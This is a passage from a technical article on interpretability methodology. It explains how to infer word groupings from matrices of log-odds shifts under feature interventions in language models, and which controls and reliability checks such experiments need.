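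With the four interventions in the table, the distance is 0.14 between cat and dog and 0.21 between car and bus. Every animal is 0.88 from every vehicle. Any threshold between 0.21 and 0.88 gives the two expected groups.

### Adding features for size

Suppose the experimenter also weakens a feature for small things and one for large things, where "small" and "large" are relative to other pets or other vehicles. The first intervention shifts cat, dog, car and bus by −1, 0, −0.8 and 0, and the second shifts them by 0, −1, 0 and −0.8. The table gives the distances for different sets of interventions. The last column assumes three features for small things and three for large things, with the same effects as the originals.

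| Pair | Four word features | Two size features | All six | Four word and six size features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Car and bus | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Cat and car | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Dog and bus | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Cat and bus, or dog and car | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The size features alone group cat with car and dog with bus. Using all six interventions separates the animals from the vehicles again, but adding enough size features brings back the grouping by size. The grouping changes with the mix of interventions even though the model stays the same.

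The distances in the column for all six interventions also suggest that two groups aren't enough. If the words divided only into animals and vehicles, cat would be equally far from car and bus, but the distances are 0.73 and 0.89. Weighting word features and size features equally would stop the larger set from dominating, but equal weights are also a choice. Reporting the groups for each set of features separately is more informative.

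### What a nested logit would get wrong

Fitting a nested logit directly to the shares would tend to produce the wrong groups. In a nested logit, when an option is withdrawn, its share goes mainly to the others in its nest, as *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) illustrates. But weakening the cat feature lowers dog as well as cat, and multiplies the odds of car against dog by about 2.2. If we model this as a fall in cat's utility alone, with $\lambda$ between zero and one, car looks like a better candidate for cat's nest than dog does.

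Allowing $\lambda$ to exceed one lets similar options fall together, but the estimates make little sense. With starting shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, $\lambda$ for the animal nest must be about 8.3 to reproduce the first row of the matrix and about 10.9 to reproduce the second. With $\lambda$ at 8.3, the formula predicts that removing cat from the list would cut dog's share from 30% to about 0.2%, although a similar option would normally gain share. A mixed logit can't fit the first row if only cat's utility falls, because dog's share would then have to rise.

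The distance between columns avoids this problem if it excludes interventions aimed at either word in a pair. Cat and dog then have a distance of zero, because the features for cars and buses moved neither. The distance would also be zero if the shares came from a nested logit with both animals in one nest, even though dog would then gain whenever cat's utility fell. The distance therefore finds the group in both cases. The direction of dog's shift shows whether cat lost share because the intervention removed shared support or because it made cat less available.

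### Comparing a tree, attributes and a space

Trees, overlapping attributes and continuous spaces can all use the same formula for the shifts:

$$\Delta_{rj}\approx c_r+\sum_a b_{ra}\,w_{aj}.$$

Here $c_r$ is the shift that intervention $r$ gives every option, $b_{ra}$ is its effect on attribute $a$, and $w_{aj}$ is how much of that attribute option $j$ has. In a tree, each $w_{aj}$ is zero or one, and any two groups are either separate or nested. With overlapping attributes, each $w_{aj}$ is still zero or one, but groups can also partly overlap. In a continuous space, $w_{aj}$ can be any number.

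With enough attributes or dimensions, the more flexible versions always fit the original data at least as well, so the comparison has to use new interventions. For each new intervention, one estimates $c_r$ and the $b_{ra}$ from its effects on some of the options, then predicts its effects on the rest.

The table applies this to two rows from the example, with the shifts for cat, dog and car shown and the shift for bus hidden. The two-group tree predicts that bus will move with car. The model with attributes for both kind and size predicts that the gap between bus and car will equal the gap between dog and cat.

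| Feature weakened | Actual shift for bus | Tree | Kind and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Small things | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The tree predicts the effect of the cat feature exactly but is badly wrong for the size feature, while the attribute model is slightly wrong for both. A test using only word features would therefore favour the tree, so the held-out interventions should include every kind that the conclusion is meant to cover. Four words are too few to test a continuous space as well, because a plane needs three revealed shifts to predict a fourth and is hard to distinguish from two attributes with so few words.

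Psychologists faced the same choice with judgments of similarity. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll generated artificial data from planes and trees. The kind of model that had generated the data fitted it better at every noise level, and the proportion of elongated triangles helped to distinguish planes from trees. In the first matrix, cat, dog and car form an elongated triangle typical of a tree, with sides of 0.14, 0.88 and 0.88.

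Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, offer a compromise, a tree with marks on its branches for groups that cut across it. In a tree with branches for animals and vehicles, for example, cat and car could both be marked "small". But an experimenter comparing structures can only choose among those included, a limitation that Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum identify in earlier methods for choosing among trees, rings, chains and grids. The best of three models may still predict badly, so the experimenter should report its prediction error as well as its rank.

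### Controls

Several things besides a shared category can make two options move together.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | The options move together under almost any disturbance |
| Several strengths and layers | The group appears only at one setting |
| Similarity between output vectors | The pattern comes only from the last step of the model |
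| Word statistics | The texts used to find the features share vocabulary |
| Names with the same number of tokens | Longer names move differently because of their length |
| Logits on ordinary prompts | The options simply tend to occur in the same contexts |

Output vectors, word statistics and ordinary logits each give a similarity score for every pair of options. Averaging the revealed shifts, with more weight on similar options, gives a prediction of a hidden shift. If output vectors predict new interventions as well as the estimated groups do, the groups add nothing to what the model's weights already show. The same test is needed for word statistics, because they accounted for the closeness between Gangloff's mathematical concepts.

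#### Random directions and the size of an effect

A random direction usually changes the output less than a direction of the same length found from data. Shafran and Geva found that directions made from differences in average activations had 90% more capacity than random ones. A group might therefore seem absent under random directions only because they barely changed the logits. It would help to include a second set of random directions, scaled to change the output as much as the chosen features do.

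*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) shows that the replacement answers are much better evidence than the loss of the original answer. The experiments ablated features linked to one answer and turned up features linked to another. On questions about the United States, intervening on the chosen features removed the original answer 93% of the time, while intervening on matched random features removed it 83% of the time. The chosen features produced the intended new answer in 31% of cases, compared with 5% for the random ones. On questions about books, the random features removed the original answer more often than the chosen ones did.

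*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also used a random control well. It removed a 20-dimensional part of the activations that carried information about position. This raised the prediction loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0011 for a random part of equal dimension. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028, and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. A loss doesn't show what replaced the right token, but the same breakdown by token type would work for log-odds shifts.

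#### Strength, sign and length

A feature can have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied one in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Suppressing it at a moderate strength reduced the disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%. It also made the model write as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, while the text stayed about as varied as before. At twice that strength, the variety of words fell to about a third of normal. Testing only one strength would have missed either the change of voice or the loss of variety. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that tokens outside the target concept tend to peak at lower strengths, so a group should appear at several strengths before an experimenter relies on it.

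Subtracting a concept can raise the logits of tokens whose output vectors point away from it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The subtraction itself raised their logits, so they aren't good candidates for publishing's closest substitutes. Comparing each output vector with the subtracted direction would identify such tokens.

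An intervention's effect depends on where it is applied as well as its strength. Shafran and Geva gave models the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed towards green at different tokens. Pushing at the earlier word "green" affected the probability of "green" more than three times as much as pushing at the end of the prompt, although the output was more sensitive to changes at the end. Repeating the experiment at several positions and layers would show whether a weak result comes from the feature or from where the experimenter changed it.

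When names differ in length, it is safest to compare only those with the same number of tokens. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) instead checked afterwards whether differences in answer length could explain its results. The correlation between length difference and success was −0.35, which was not statistically significant, and the most successful pair of tasks had answers of different lengths. This is evidence against length as the main explanation, but a correlation of that size could still affect a grouping based on small shifts.

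#### Options that occur together

Words can look linked because the same contexts favour them, even if the model handles them separately. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. Suppose a model stores the choice of verb in one direction and its grammatical number in another. Removing the second direction still leaves number easy to predict from the verb, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the first direction also encodes number.

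They solve this by pairing the two parts independently, including in combinations that never occur naturally, and measuring what each part contributes. For a matrix of options, a simpler first check is to record the logits on many ordinary prompts and see which options rise and fall together. If these correlations predict the effects of new interventions as well as the existing intervention data does, the interventions have added little.

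This control can be too strict. Gordon and colleagues argue that their clusters form because tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons in the training data. A model could therefore learn a real category from words that occur together, and that category would closely match the ordinary correlations. The control tests whether interventions add evidence, but a match doesn't prove that the category is absent.

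### How reliably an intervention changes its target

Even a careful analysis of the matrix can fail if the interventions don't do what the experimenter intended. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested whether interventions had their intended effect in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They changed the model's representation of whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then used separately trained classifiers to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the target property changed. Selectivity measures how well the intervention preserved another property, the grammatical number of a nearby noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

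| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for the last layer, at the settings that gave each method its highest reliability. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in the last three, so no method was reliable in every layer. More reliable interventions tended to have larger effects on the model's choice of verb.

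Removal may have scored low partly because of how Canby and colleagues measured it. The subject of an English sentence always has a number, singular or plural, so the classifiers had no examples of successful removal. Still, INLP and AlterRep use the same underlying classifiers, and switching the value worked much better than removing it.

An experimenter looking for groups should try replacements as well as ablations, such as giving a feature for pets the value it has in a prompt about transport. If the replacement also adds support for vehicles, car and bus may rise while cat and dog fall, so replacements and ablations need separate rows in the matrix. Edits also need to be selective. An edit meant for animals could link cat with car if it also changes size, and the matrix alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

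### Whether the model uses the feature

An intervention can also change the right feature and still reveal little about how the model normally works. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names the model doesn't know. With strong steering on this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. But setting the feature to a high value within its natural range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

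They then tested features at values taken from ordinary prompts. Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that produces a behaviour into a similar prompt that doesn't. Removal copies the value the other way. For rescue, they changed an earlier part of the model and then restored the feature to its original value. The table gives installation and removal effects as fractions of the natural difference between the prompts, and rescue as the fraction of the earlier change that it reversed.

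| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Published feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |

The agreement features passed all three tests. The behaviour in that case was the gap between the logits of a singular and a plural verb, which is the same kind of quantity as the entries in a matrix of log-odds shifts. The direction in Llama could produce nearly the whole natural difference, but removing it had little effect. A weak removal effect doesn't prove that the direction is unused, because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

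The results also depend on how one writes a value into the model. For the agreement features, Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested feature values more exactly. Rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56 because the two methods changed other parts of the activation differently.

In the cat and dog example, some of the interventions should therefore use values from ordinary prompts. If the two words fall together only when a feature is far outside its natural range, there is little evidence that the model normally treats them alike. The experimenter could also run a rescue test by weakening an early feature for animals, confirming that both words lose log-odds against the vehicles, and then restoring a later feature that might carry the effect. If both words recover, at least part of the shared loss passed through that later feature. If only "cat" recovers, the later feature supports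 cats rather than animals in general.
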